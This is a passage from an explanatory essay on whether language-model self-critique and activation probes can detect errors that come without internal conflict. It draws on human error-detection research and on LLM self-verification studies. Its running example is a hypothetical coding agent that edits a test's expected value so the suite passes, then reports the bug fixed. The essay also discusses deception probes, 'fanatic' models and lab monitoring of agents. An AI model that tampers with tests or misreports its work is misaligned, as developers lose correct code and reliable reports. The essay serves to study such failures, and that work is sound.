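# Can self-critique catch failures a model does not register as internal conflict?

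## The question and the terms it needs

Language models make many kinds of mistakes, from a wrong date in an essay to a program that only looks as if it works. People can check the output, but models now write far more than anyone has time to read. Some developers therefore also ask the model to review its own work and fix what it finds. Others look for signs of a problem in the numbers the model computes as it writes.

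These methods may succeed only when the model already contains some conflict over what it is doing, much as a person who lies also knows the truth. If so, a model that goes wrong without any such conflict would pass its own review and show nothing unusual inside. Whether the methods have this limit depends on the kind of failure and on the information a check can use.

### Critique and correction

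Self-critique is a model's assessment of its own output or action, given during the act or after it. Suppose a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If a user asks whether that is right and the model replies that it is not, the reply is self-critique. If the model then changes its answer to Canberra, the critique and the revision together are self-correction.

Researchers call self-correction intrinsic when the model gets no new information from outside between the two answers. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, describe a common procedure with three prompts, which ask in turn for an answer, a critique of that answer, and a revision guided by the critique. If the user had pasted in an encyclopaedia entry on Canberra, the correction would no longer be intrinsic. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*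 (2024) lists other outside sources, such as search engines, programs that run code, human feedback and stronger models. A model that improves with outside help has not shown that it could find the error alone. The distinction is not entirely clean, though, because even asking "Is that right?" can hint that something is wrong.

### Log-probabilities, activations and probes

A model writes text in small pieces, and at each step it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. The log-probability of an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the words it produced. For an answer of several pieces, the logarithms add up:

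log P(answer) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ given w₁) + log p(w₃ given w₁ and w₂) + …

If the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.6, the natural logarithm of that probability is about −0.5. A probability of 0.05 gives about −3.0. Values near zero therefore mean that the words were highly predictable to the model, but predictable words can still be false, as when they repeat a popular misconception.

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a model's activations as long lists of numbers that the model computes between reading words and producing them. While a model processes "The capital of Australia is", for example, each of its layers computes one list for each piece of the sentence, and nobody can read these lists directly.

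A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the text or of the model's behaviour. To build a probe for false statements, a researcher might run several hundred true and false sentences about cities through the model and record the activations z for each. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and an offset b so that the score σ(w·z + b) is near 1 for false sentences and near 0 for true ones. (The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) The probe can then score new sentences. But it learns whatever distinguishes the two training sets, so if all the false sentences happened to be about Australia, it might detect mentions of Australia instead of falsehood.

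Researchers often grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random bad case above a random good one. Suppose a probe gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and gives two honest answers 0.5 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm, because whoever deploys the detector must still choose a cut-off score, and bad cases may be rare. If 10 of 10,000 actions are bad, a detector that catches 90% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones will raise 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones.

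### Four ways to get the same edit

Suppose an online shop gives ten per cent off orders of €100 or more. A test checks that an order of exactly €100 costs €90, and it fails because the code applies the discount only to orders of more than €100. A developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code, to fix the bug. The agent changes the expected price in the test from €90 to €100 and leaves the faulty condition in place. Every test now passes, and the agent reports that it has fixed the bug.

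Developers know this behaviour well. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls it test-oracle tampering, where the oracle is whatever decides which output counts as correct. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists modifying or deleting tests as a known form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in training without completing the intended task. The reward for a coding task usually comes from running tests, so training can reinforce a trick that makes them pass just as it would a real repair. In the shop, the edit also spoils the most natural outside check, because an agent that reruns the suite to review its work will get a pass.

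The changed line looks the same whatever led to it, but the agent's state when it made the change can vary widely. A system is in internal conflict when, as it acts, it represents something that disagrees with what it is doing. Psychologists use a related idea, conflict monitoring, to explain how people notice their own slips. Saying that a model "believes" or "judges" something is shorthand for what it represents and how it answers, and implies nothing about experience.

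In a registered failure, internal conflict accompanies the edit: the agent represents that the test is right and that the developer wants the discount code repaired, but rewrites the test anyway because a passing suite ends the job. A candid agent would admit this if asked afterwards, while a less candid one would claim to have repaired the discount code. *The Verification Horizon* describes a related case in which an agent acknowledged a constraint on modifying tests and then wrote a new file into the test directory. Even this case may not involve conflict, because the agent may have thought that adding a file did not count as modifying one.

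In unapplied judgement, the agent is able to recognise a failure but registers no conflict while committing it. For example, it finds two numbers that don't match, 90 and 100, and makes them match. Nothing it represents while editing marks the change as wrong, but if someone showed it the edit and asked, it would say this was not a proper repair. Similarly, a person can overlook "teh" in their own letter even though they know how to spell "the".

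A mistaken belief is something false that the model takes to be true. Suppose the shop's files include an old planning note, according to which the discount will soon apply only above €100. The shop later dropped the plan, but the agent reads the note, concludes that the test is out of date and updates it. Programmers often update outdated tests, so the edit is right given what the agent believes. If asked, the agent would sincerely explain that the test no longer matched the pricing rule. Thinking hard about its own conduct would not help it much, because it doesn't know that the shop dropped the plan.

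In an endorsed failure, the agent has all the facts and still judges the edit to be right. It knows that the test is correct and that the developer wanted a repair, but it believes a passing suite serves the developer better than a delayed release. If asked, it would describe the edit accurately and defend it. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, contrasts a "liar", a model that knows its behaviour is harmful and hides this, with a "fanatic", a model that believes its harmful behaviour is virtuous. The liar is a case of registered failure and the fanatic of endorsed failure. The border between endorsed failure and factual error is blurred, because the fanatic could be said to have a false belief about what is good. A workable test is to correct the facts and see whether the agent's verdict changes. The agent that trusted the planning note should withdraw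 its edit when it learns that the shop dropped the plan, but the agent that endorses the edit has no such error to correct.

| Kind of failure | Conflict while editing? | "Was this edit right?" | "Is it right to rewrite a correct test so that it passes?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered failure | Yes | No, if candid | No, if candid |
| Unapplied judgement | No | No | No |
| Mistaken belief | No | Yes | No |
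| Endorsed failure | No | Yes | Yes |

Questioning the agent afterwards cannot distinguish all of these cases. A candid agent that knew what it was doing gives the same answers as one that never considered the matter, and they differ only in their states at the time of the edit. A dishonest agent can give the answers in any row. Wording also matters, since "Do all the tests pass?" would get a truthful yes in every case. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) concede a similar limit in their own self-report method, since a model may be honest about what people ask it and still leave out what nobody thought to ask.

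Researchers who test lie detectors face a related difficulty. They often use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that detection results are hard to interpret unless the researchers have verified that the model holds the hidden belief it is supposed to be lying about. If it doesn't, the detector may flag nothing because the model isn't lying.

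### Three claims about conflict

The strong claim is that without conflict at the time of acting, there is nothing for a check to detect. It concerns only checks that rely on the model itself, since a developer who reads the changed test can object to it whatever the agent had in mind. According to Haralambiev, probes for deception assume that misalignment (aims that differ from what the developers intended) leads to conflict, and that conflict leads to a detectable signal. Even if both assumptions hold, the strong claim does not follow, because something other than conflict could also produce a detectable signal.

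Unapplied judgement is the obvious place to look for a counterexample. If a later question can bring out the agent's objection to an edit it made without conflict, the strong claim is false for self-critique. A defender could limit the claim to probes that read activations at the moment of the edit. But a probe need not look for conflict. Someone could train one to recognise that an agent is changing the expected value in a test, which the shop's agent does in all four cases, though a simple script that compares files could do the same. Programmers also change expected values for good reasons, so such a probe would find the edits without telling the bad ones from the good.

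A weaker claim is that detection needs some information, inside the model or supplied to it, that is inconsistent with the act. For the shop's agent, this might be a standard it holds but has not applied, the current pricing rule, or an instruction never to touch the tests. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) makes this claim more precise for factual questions. When a model always writes the most probable next token, the log-probabilities that selected the answer also favour it, so they give no reason to reject it. To find an error, the model needs an evaluation signal, which is an internal assessment of the finished answer that is partly independent of the process that produced it. This signal can arise once the answer is complete, even if the model was not in conflict while answering.

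The weaker claim is close to a truism in its general form, since no check can condemn an act if everything the check draws on agrees with the act. It becomes informative when we ask where a particular method gets the disagreeing information and whether the model will give that information any weight. Endorsed failure makes the second question hard, because an agent can read an instruction never to edit tests, weigh it against the release date, and overrule it.

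The practical claim is that current methods catch little beyond registered failures. This could be true even if the strong claim is false, because the information needed to catch other failures may exist without any current method using it. A better prompt or probe could also make the practical claim false next year. To test it, researchers need examples of each kind of failure and a separate count for each, since a detector could earn a respectable overall score on a mixture from registered failures alone. If a probe misses an endorsed failure, that result supports the practical claim only for that probe and does not show that every possible method would have missed the failure.

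### What developers already rely on

If the practical claim is right, a clean self-review or a quiet probe is some evidence against registered failures and very little against anything else. Many software teams would need to know that. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. (CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.)

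Anthropic's own practice has more layers of checking. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude also reviews and fixes most changes at least once before the team asks a person to look. It runs the tests, and then a second agent examines the changes in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced them. In the online shop example, the tests would pass. The second agent might well catch an unapplied judgement, because its task is to check whether the edit is correct. But it might also find the same old planning note and make the same mistake.

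OpenAI uses models to judge actions as well as code. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system in which an OpenAI model reviews the tool use and reasoning of the company's coding agents after a session and sends suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experimental method for training a model to write a second output after its main answer, reporting where it broke instructions or took shortcuts.

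Probes have also moved towards practical use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes at Google DeepMind to catch people who misuse the model, rather than dishonesty in the model itself. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses a probe to score how likely a model's answers are to be deceptive, so that scarce expert checking during training can go where it matters most. A falsehood that the probe scores as honest could miss that check, and training might then reward it.

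Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also uses activations as evidence of what the model intended, but its tool turns them into sentences instead of a score. A Claude-based investigator compared those sentences with what the model had written, mostly in transcripts that monitoring had already flagged. One pattern it reported, "awareness of wrongdoing", resembles registered failure. In another, the model took a consequential step that the user had not asked for while internally representing the user as having approved it. That looks more like a mistaken belief, which the investigator could recognise only because it had the transcript, which contained no approval.

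## How people detect their own errors

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people notice their own errors, mostly with tasks so easy that nearly every error is a lapse. This research did much to shape the idea of internal conflict, and it also produced some of the best evidence that people can notice an error without such conflict.

Patrick Rabbitt, who began this work, asked people to press keys in response to simple stimuli and to signal whenever they pressed the wrong one. *The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) summarises his results. In one experiment, young adults caught 79% of their errors and took about 700 milliseconds to signal each one. When the next stimulus appeared 150 milliseconds after an error, they caught only 56%. Corrections came much faster than signals, after about 250 milliseconds on average. Some followed the wrong key press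 within 20 milliseconds, which hardly leaves time to notice an error and then decide to correct it.

Rabbitt proposed that people detect their errors because the brain keeps processing the stimulus after the hand has moved. He and a colleague compared this to a committee that announces its decision before all the votes are in, then discovers its mistake when the rest are counted. If they were right, people should correct more errors when the stimulus stays visible for longer, and in their experiments people did.

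### Conflict between two responses

Much of the later research uses the flanker task. A participant sees a row of letters and responds only to the middle one, the target, for example with the left hand for H and the right hand for S. The letters on either side are the flankers. In HHHHH the flankers are assigned to the same hand as the target, but in SSHSS they are assigned to the other hand. People respond more slowly and make more errors on rows like SSHSS.

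*Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) used tasks like this to fill a gap in theories of attention, which described how the brain exerts control over a task but not how it detects that a task needs more control. The paper proposed that the brain monitors conflict, defined as the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations, and tightens control when conflict rises.

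They placed the monitor in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Brain-imaging studies had found activity there when people overrode a habit, such as reading the word "red" when asked to name the green ink it was printed in. The region was also active when people thought of a verb to go with a noun, a task with many acceptable answers. After people had practised the same nouns several times, that activity was no longer detectable, presumably because one answer came to mind without competition.

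To measure conflict, Botvinick and colleagues borrowed a formula from the theory of neural networks:

conflict = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two responses, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. Incompatible responses inhibit each other, so w is negative and the minus sign makes the result positive. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the product of their activations times a constant. Setting the constant to 1 gives these illustrative values:

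| Situation | Correct response | Wrong response | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an ordinary correct answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| After an error, when the correct response has caught up | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| After an error, when the person never saw the target | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

The product is large only when both responses are active. In the second row it is four times as large as after a correct answer, so a monitor with a suitable threshold would catch the error. In the third row the answer is also wrong, but nothing competes with the wrong response, so there is less conflict than after a correct answer and the monitor would miss the error.

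Yeung and colleagues tested the idea in a computer simulation of the flanker task. Random noise sometimes made the simulation respond before it had fully processed the target. When this response was wrong, continued processing activated the correct response while the wrong one was still strong, and conflict rose. After a correct response, further processing only strengthened that response. Difficult rows also produced conflict on correct trials, but nearly all of it came before the response, so conflict after the response was the useful sign of an error.

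They then built a detector that signalled an error whenever conflict after the response passed a threshold. The first version gave many false alarms because a little conflict lingered after correct responses too. In 1,000 trials with 90 errors, a threshold that caught 75% of the errors gave 68 true alarms and 41 false ones. When the detector waited about 100 milliseconds before measuring, it could catch 95% of the errors, and fewer than 3% of its alarms were false. People in Rabbitt's experiments caught 80% to 95% of their errors when they had enough time, and 7% to 9% of their signals were false alarms.

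So a very simple mechanism can detect errors about as well as people can, without ever checking whether an answer is correct. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove people use it. A person who relied on it alone would fit the strong claim, because they couldn't detect an error that produced no conflict.

### Two brain responses to an error

Scalp electrodes can pick up small voltage changes when someone makes an error, although researchers usually have to average many trials to see them. The error-related negativity (ERN) is a dip in voltage over the front and middle of the head that begins around the time of the wrong response and peaks within about 100 milliseconds. The error positivity (Pe) is a rise in voltage further back on the head, about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the response.

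Yeung and colleagues explain the ERN as conflict after the response. In their simulation, this conflict peaked 80 milliseconds after the error, close to the timing of the real ERN. The simulation also accounted for other researchers' finding that the ERN was larger after errors on easy rows such as HHHHH than on difficult ones. This had looked like evidence against their explanation because difficult rows ought to cause more conflict. When every letter points to the correct response, that response catches up faster after an error, so conflict at that moment is higher.

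They also made a new prediction that a similar dip should appear before correct responses to difficult rows if the monitor responds to any conflict. They recorded such a dip, apparently from the same brain region. Relative to the response, it peaked 144 milliseconds earlier than the ERN did on error trials, and the simulation gave the same interval.

Two other accounts of the ERN compete with that of Yeung and colleagues. In one, the mismatch account, the brain compares a copy of the command it sent to the hand with the response the stimulus called for, and the ERN signals that the two differ. Yeung and colleagues object that when the ERN begins, the wrong response is still the more active one, so the comparison should not yet show a difference.

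According to the prediction-error account, the ERN is a learning signal that things are going worse than expected, produced when the brain recognises a combination of stimulus and response that tends to end badly. This explains why a similar dip follows bad news about performance, even when the person has made no response. Yeung and colleagues concede that their own theory cannot yet explain that dip. But the prediction-error account does not explain why the anterior cingulate cortex is also active when people answer correctly.

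For present purposes, what the accounts share matters more than which of them is right. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, point out that all three require the brain to represent the correct response. Without it, the product in the conflict formula stays near zero, and the mismatch account has nothing to compare the action with. The prediction-error account needs an expectation about the correct response that the actual response can violate. (The requirement is perhaps loosest here, since a system could in principle learn that a certain action always ends badly without ever learning which action is right.)

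Many researchers think the size of the Pe instead reflects how much evidence of an error the brain has gathered, and that the person becomes aware of the error once this evidence passes a threshold. Conflict may supply some of the evidence, but so might the feel of the wrong finger moving or a change in heart rate.

### Do unnoticed errors leave a trace?

If an unnoticed error still produced an error-related negativity (ERN), the brain would be registering a conflict that the person could not report. Recording brain activity would then reveal errors that self-critique misses, as developers hope probes will do for language models.

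A 2001 experiment by Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues seemed to show that the brain can register errors that people don't notice. Participants had to look away from a cue, and they sometimes glanced towards it without realising. The error-related negativity (ERN), a brain signal that follows mistakes, was the same size whether or not they reported the error. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, count eleven studies that repeated the finding, but six in which the ERN was larger after errors that people noticed.

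Some researchers suspect that many "unnoticed" errors were half-noticed, because a cautious person who is only fairly sure of having made an error may not report it. If a noticed or suspected error produced an error-related negativity (ERN) of −5 microvolts and an unnoticed one produced none, 100 unreported errors, 60 of them suspected, would average −3 microvolts. Unnoticed errors would then appear to produce an ERN.

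Shalgi and Deouell asked participants to judge whether each of their responses was correct and then bet money on that judgement. When people made an error but bet heavily that they had been right, the scalp voltage looked the same as after a correct response, with no detectable error-related negativity (ERN).

Later experiments have not quite settled the matter. In *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* (Kirschner, Humann and colleagues, 2020), 63 people judged whether numbers were above or below 55, but had to press a different button for two special numbers and for any number that appeared twice in a row. They noticed only 58% of their errors. In the 32 people whose brain activity was recorded, the Pe was clearly larger after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones. The ERN was also larger, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the main analysis and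 reached it in a variant.

The researchers also trained a classifier to tell from the brain activity after a single error whether the person had noticed it. This is close to what a probe does with a model's activations. The classifier was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and was most accurate about 260 milliseconds after the error, when the Pe occurs. Participants slowed down slightly on the trial after a noticed error, but not after an unnoticed one.

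In *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020) found that whether the error-related negativity (ERN) differed between noticed and unnoticed errors depended on how they measured it. Their 31 participants had to hold back a key press on certain trials, and they noticed 81% of their errors. Measured in the usual way, the ERN was about the same for noticed and unnoticed errors (−1.32 and −1.09 microvolts). When the researchers kept only brain rhythms of four to eight cycles per second, it was larger for noticed errors (−1.18 against −0.70), though unnoticed errors still differed from correct responses. But the participants did not say how confident they were, so some errors counted as unnoticed may have been partly noticed.

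The case for a hidden error signal is therefore weaker than it looked in 2001. The betting experiment, the most direct test, counts against it. The Pe follows awareness much more consistently than the ERN does.

### Awareness without the early signal

A separate question is whether people need the early signal to notice an error. In *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015) studied three groups of seven men: one with damage to the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex and neighbouring tissue, one with brain damage outside the frontal lobes, and one healthy. Everyone did a flanker task with arrows and said aloud after each response whether it was right.

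In the two comparison groups, the voltage was about 10 microvolts lower after errors than after correct responses. In the patients, the difference was only 1.8 microvolts. Yet they judged their own responses about as well as the others did. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, they and the other patients scored 97.7, and the healthy men scored 99.0. Their error positivity (Pe) was also intact.

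The patients' voltage dipped after errors much as everyone else's did, but it also dipped after correct responses, so the ERN no longer differed between the two. The comparison groups were between three and four percentage points more accurate after an error than after a correct response. The patients showed no such improvement, apparently because of this change in the ERN. The results are tentative because each group had only seven people, but they suggest that this early signal helps people adjust their behaviour, even though they can recognise an error without it.

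These patients could still see the target, however, so their brains could work out the correct response a moment late and detect that it differed from the one they had made. To test whether people can detect an error without knowing the right answer, researchers had to make that answer unavailable.

### Knowing an answer is wrong without knowing the right one

Francesco Di Gregorio, Martin Maier and Marco Steinhauser did this in 2018 with a flanker task that had three possible responses. The flankers always called for a different response from the target, and participants knew that responding to the flankers was always an error. On a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern appeared instead of the target. Participants who pressed the flankers' key on these trials could tell that they were wrong, but not which of the other two keys would have been right. These errors produced a Pe but no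 ERN. The researchers did not ask participants whether they noticed their errors, so they could only infer awareness from the Pe.

Dumsky and colleagues, including all three of those researchers, repeated the experiment and added the missing question. Each trial showed seven letters, with the target in the middle and three identical flankers on each side. The experiment used six letters, with two assigned to each of three keys. When the target was P and the flankers were M, for instance, the target and flankers had different keys. A pattern covered the target after 133 or 250 milliseconds, or the target never appeared. The researchers told participants to guess when they could not identify the target, and reminded them that responding to the flankers was always wrong. After each response, participants pressed another key to report that it was correct, that it was an error, or that they did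 not know.

Thirty-three people took part. They practised both tasks on one day and came back within two days for a test of 864 trials. The researchers had planned for about 20 participants but recruited more when they found that some people rarely reported errors on the trials without a target. They split the group at a detection rate of 40%, and the main results describe only the 21 people above it.

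When the target was missing, these 21 people pressed the flankers' key 31% of the time, close to the third expected from random guessing, so knowing the rule evidently did little to stop them. But they then reported 82% of these presses as errors, almost the same rate as for flanker errors with a visible target (84%). When they had pressed one of the other two keys, they said "error" only 3% of the time and "don't know" 93% of the time, which is sensible because they couldn't tell whether such a guess was right.

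The brain recordings followed the same pattern. With a visible target, flanker errors produced an ERN of −1.25 microvolts and a Pe of 2.75 microvolts. Without a visible target, the Pe was still 2.43 microvolts, but the ERN was −0.08 microvolts, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also searched for an ERN that might peak at a different time in each person and found none. Guesses on the other two keys produced a smaller Pe of 1.54 microvolts, possibly because a guess between the two remaining keys has an even chance of being wrong, whereas pressing the flankers' key is always wrong.

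This is the situation in the last row of the conflict table, where the wrong response is active and the correct one barely is, so a conflict monitor could not detect the error. The participants correctly judged their response wrong by combining their knowledge of what they had pressed with a rule that excluded it.

The evidence for a Pe is firmer than the evidence that the ERN was absent. No response can be correct when there is no target, so the researchers used correct responses to targets shown for 133 milliseconds as the baseline. Flanker errors did show a small negative difference of −0.55 microvolts when the baseline came from the 250-millisecond trials, which the researchers attributed to differences between the two sets of correct trials. The ERN without a target was clearly smaller than with a 250-millisecond target, but not reliably smaller than with a 133-millisecond one. A direct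 test of whether the ERN and the Pe changed differently across the conditions just missed significance (p = 0.054). Dumsky and colleagues also acknowledge that some conflict may have remained, for instance between the key assigned to the flankers and the other two keys. The 2018 experiment found the same pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The other 12 participants noticed errors about as well as everyone else when the target was visible, but rarely when it was missing, even though they had heard the same rule. Their Pe was also smaller when the target was missing. Dumsky and colleagues suggest that these participants either did not notice that they had pressed the flankers' key or ignored what the rule implied, and that they may have relied more on the early signal, which was absent on these trials. Something like the practical claim was true of these participants, who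 mostly caught errors that came with conflict, although they had the information to catch the others.

### Slips and mistakes

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason distinguished two broad kinds of error, slips and mistakes. In a slip, the plan is right but the person carries it out wrong, like a cook who means to add sugar and picks up the salt. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong, as when a cook correctly follows a recipe that contains a misprint. The cook can catch the slip by looking at the jar, but checking each step against the recipe won't reveal the misprint.

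Shalgi and Deouell distinguish slips from mistakes by what information the person has. Mistyping a familiar word is a slip, because you have everything you need to spot the error. If you guess wrongly at the spelling of a new word, that is a mistake, and the gap in your knowledge that caused it also makes it hard to detect. For that reason, Shalgi and Deouell leave mistakes out of their discussion.

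The detection rates of 79%, 81% and 84% come from tasks in which people knew the rules and could usually see what they were responding to, so they mostly describe slips and can't be used to estimate how often people catch mistakes. The 58% that Kirschner and colleagues measured may be a hint that errors are harder to detect when people have more to keep in mind. Someone who has forgotten the previous number has no reason to think that pressing the usual button is wrong when that number repeats. But the experiments differ in too many ways to compare their rates directly.

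Pressing the flankers' key when there is no target is hard to classify as a mistake or a slip. It is a mistake by the information test, because the participant lacked the information needed to answer correctly. But it is also a slip, because they knew not to follow the flankers and did so anyway. Participants could detect these errors because they had enough information to reject their answer, though not enough to find a better one.

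The coding agent in the online shop can make both kinds of error. Failing to act on a judgement it has made resembles a slip, while relying on the abandoned planning note is a mistake.

### What carries over to language models

Researchers can easily calculate conflict from a language model's next-word probabilities. Botvinick and colleagues considered a measure based on entropy, which is high when several options have similar probabilities. But this measures competition before the choice, which in people also accompanies many correct answers. In the simulation by Yeung and colleagues, conflict after the response revealed errors, and it arose because the stimulus kept supplying evidence. A language model has usually read the whole question before it starts to answer, so any later sign of an error has to come from further computation or from reading its own answer back.

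A check can rule out an answer without identifying the right one. An agent told never to edit the tests could see from its list of changed files that it had broken that rule, even if it had no idea how to fix the discount code. But like the participants, the agent might not apply a rule it has.

Other parts of the human evidence transfer poorly to language models. The ERN and the Pe are voltages on the human scalp, and these experiments give no reason to think that some layer of a model must have a counterpart to either. The researchers also largely trusted people's reports of their errors, which was reasonable because participants had little to gain from hiding a wrong key press. A model's report, however, is an output shaped by training and may not be candid.

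The participants also accepted the experimenters' definition of an error. Nobody pressed the key that matched the flankers because they believed it was the better answer. We can therefore learn a good deal from these experiments about registered failures and unapplied judgement, but they did not test people who deliberately break a rule and think they were right to do so.

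## How a language model can judge its own answer wrong

Models sometimes reject their own answers when asked to check them. The log-probabilities that led a model to answer "Sydney" don't explain why it would later reject that answer, so it must be using something else when it checks.

### Confidence from one reading or two

Psychologists have studied the same puzzle in people. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compared three models of how a person becomes confident in a choice. For example, a person might have to say whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. The person gets a noisy sensory reading x, which averages +1 when the dots move right and −1 when they move left, and answers "right" whenever x is above zero.

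In a first-order model, the reading that determines the choice also determines confidence. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and both directions are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

P(right given x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

Suppose the dots move left, but noise pushes the reading up to 0.3. The person answers "right" with a confidence of about 0.65. Their confidence can never fall below 0.5, because they would have answered "left" if the reading had favoured it.

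The limit is less strict when a question has many possible answers. An answer with a probability of 0.3 can be the most probable one and still probably be wrong, so a first-order system could report low confidence in it, but would never rank another answer higher.

In the postdecisional model, evidence keeps arriving after the choice. If the first reading was 0.3 and the next is −1.0, they add up to −0.7 and confidence in "right" drops to about 0.20, so the person now thinks they made an error.

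The second-order model bases confidence on its own reading of the dots, which may overlap with the reading behind the choice but need not match it. The person uses both this second reading and the choice itself to estimate how likely the choice was to be correct, much as they might judge a colleague who had watched the same dots. Suppose the two readings are independent and equally noisy, and the choice is correct 84% of the time. If the person chose "right", a second reading of −0.7 would leave their confidence in that answer at about 57%, even though that reading alone would make "left" 80% likely. A second reading of −1.5 would lower their confidence to about 21%.

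People seem to use their own actions in this way. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* describes two experiments in which people were better at judging their accuracy when they had information about their own response.

Error detection requires the second reading to be accurate and different enough from the first. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, fewer errors were detected when the readings were more strongly correlated, and none were detected when the readings were identical. They describe this as a "conflict" between two streams of evidence, which is a broader idea than conflict between two responses. The second stream may become available only after the act.

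Kumaran and colleagues compare the two readings in a language model to recall and recognition. To complete "The capital of Australia is", the model has to retrieve a city. Once "Sydney" is in the text, further computation can assess how well that answer fits the question. People can likewise fail to recall a name but recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

### A model marks its own answers

Kumaran and colleagues tested this idea mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, with 7,227 trivia questions. The model gave a short answer without any reasoning and chose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only Y or N. They then showed it this verdict and had it answer the question again. The model always wrote its most probable words,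 so random sampling could not explain a changed answer.

Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Some of that gain may have come from reasoning rather than checking, because the model had to give its first answers without reasoning but often included some in its final answers.

The verdicts leaned heavily towards Y. Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. For 1,000 questions, those rates work out as follows:

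| | Model says "correct" | Model says "wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| Wrong answers | 167 | 78 | 245 |
| Total | 907 | 93 | 1,000 |

The model is usually right when it rejects an answer (78 times out of 93), but it passes more than twice as many errors as it catches. Of the answers it endorses, 18% are wrong, compared with 24.5% of all answers.

Gemma changed nearly all the wrong answers it had rejected and about a quarter of the wrong answers it had just accepted. Only about a third of these changes produced a correct answer. In the 1,000-question example, it would change roughly 120 of its 245 wrong answers and correct about 40.

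The researchers also had Gemma check wrong answers that another model had written for 1,929 of the questions. It accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those from an unrelated subject. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions.

This doesn't show that the model favours its own work. Its own errors are necessarily on questions it got wrong, whereas it had correctly answered most of the questions with planted errors. That would also explain why it did so much better at replacing the planted answers, where its replacements were right 83% to 89% of the time.

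### What the activations predict

The log-probabilities of Gemma's first answers predicted reasonably well whether those answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly better than the model's stated confidence (0.74). But among the wrong answers, log-probabilities barely predicted which ones the model would later reject, while stated confidence predicted this with an AUROC of about 0.7.

This is evidence against the strong claim that a check can detect only what was in conflict when the model acted. If the model caught errors because other answers had competed with them during writing, it should have rejected the less probable errors more often than the more probable ones. It didn't, but log-probabilities are only one measure of such competition.

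Kumaran and colleagues looked for the evaluation signal by training probes on Gemma's activations at the line break straight after the answer in the verification prompt. Gemma processes text from left to right, so these activations can reflect the question and the answer but not the request to verify, which comes afterwards. Among the wrong answers, a probe about halfway through the model's layers predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.958, so the verdict was largely settled before the model read the request to verify. The best combination of log-probability and stated confidence reached 0.715.

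The figure of 0.958 measures how well the probe predicted which errors the model would reject. Every answer in that comparison was wrong, so the figure does not show whether the probe can tell wrong answers from correct ones. Across all the questions, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly the model leaned towards Y or N, but only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. A developer who used this probe instead of asking the model would get much the same verdicts and miss most of the same 167 errors.

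The activations contained a little more information than the verdict. Among the errors that Gemma endorsed, they helped predict which answers it would change anyway. They also weakly predicted which changes would succeed. For wrong answers that the model changed, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.614, while a combination of log-probability, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict scored 0.475, no better than guessing. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the figures were 0.679 and 0.575.

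A score of 0.614 is still weak. Given one revision that worked and one that failed, the probe would rank them in the wrong order almost four times in ten.

### Does the model use the signal?

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's activations while it checked 1,000 answers. They measured error detection with d′, which is 0 when a model endorses right and wrong answers equally often and rises as it endorses right answers more often than wrong ones. When they left the activations unaltered, d′ was 1.17.

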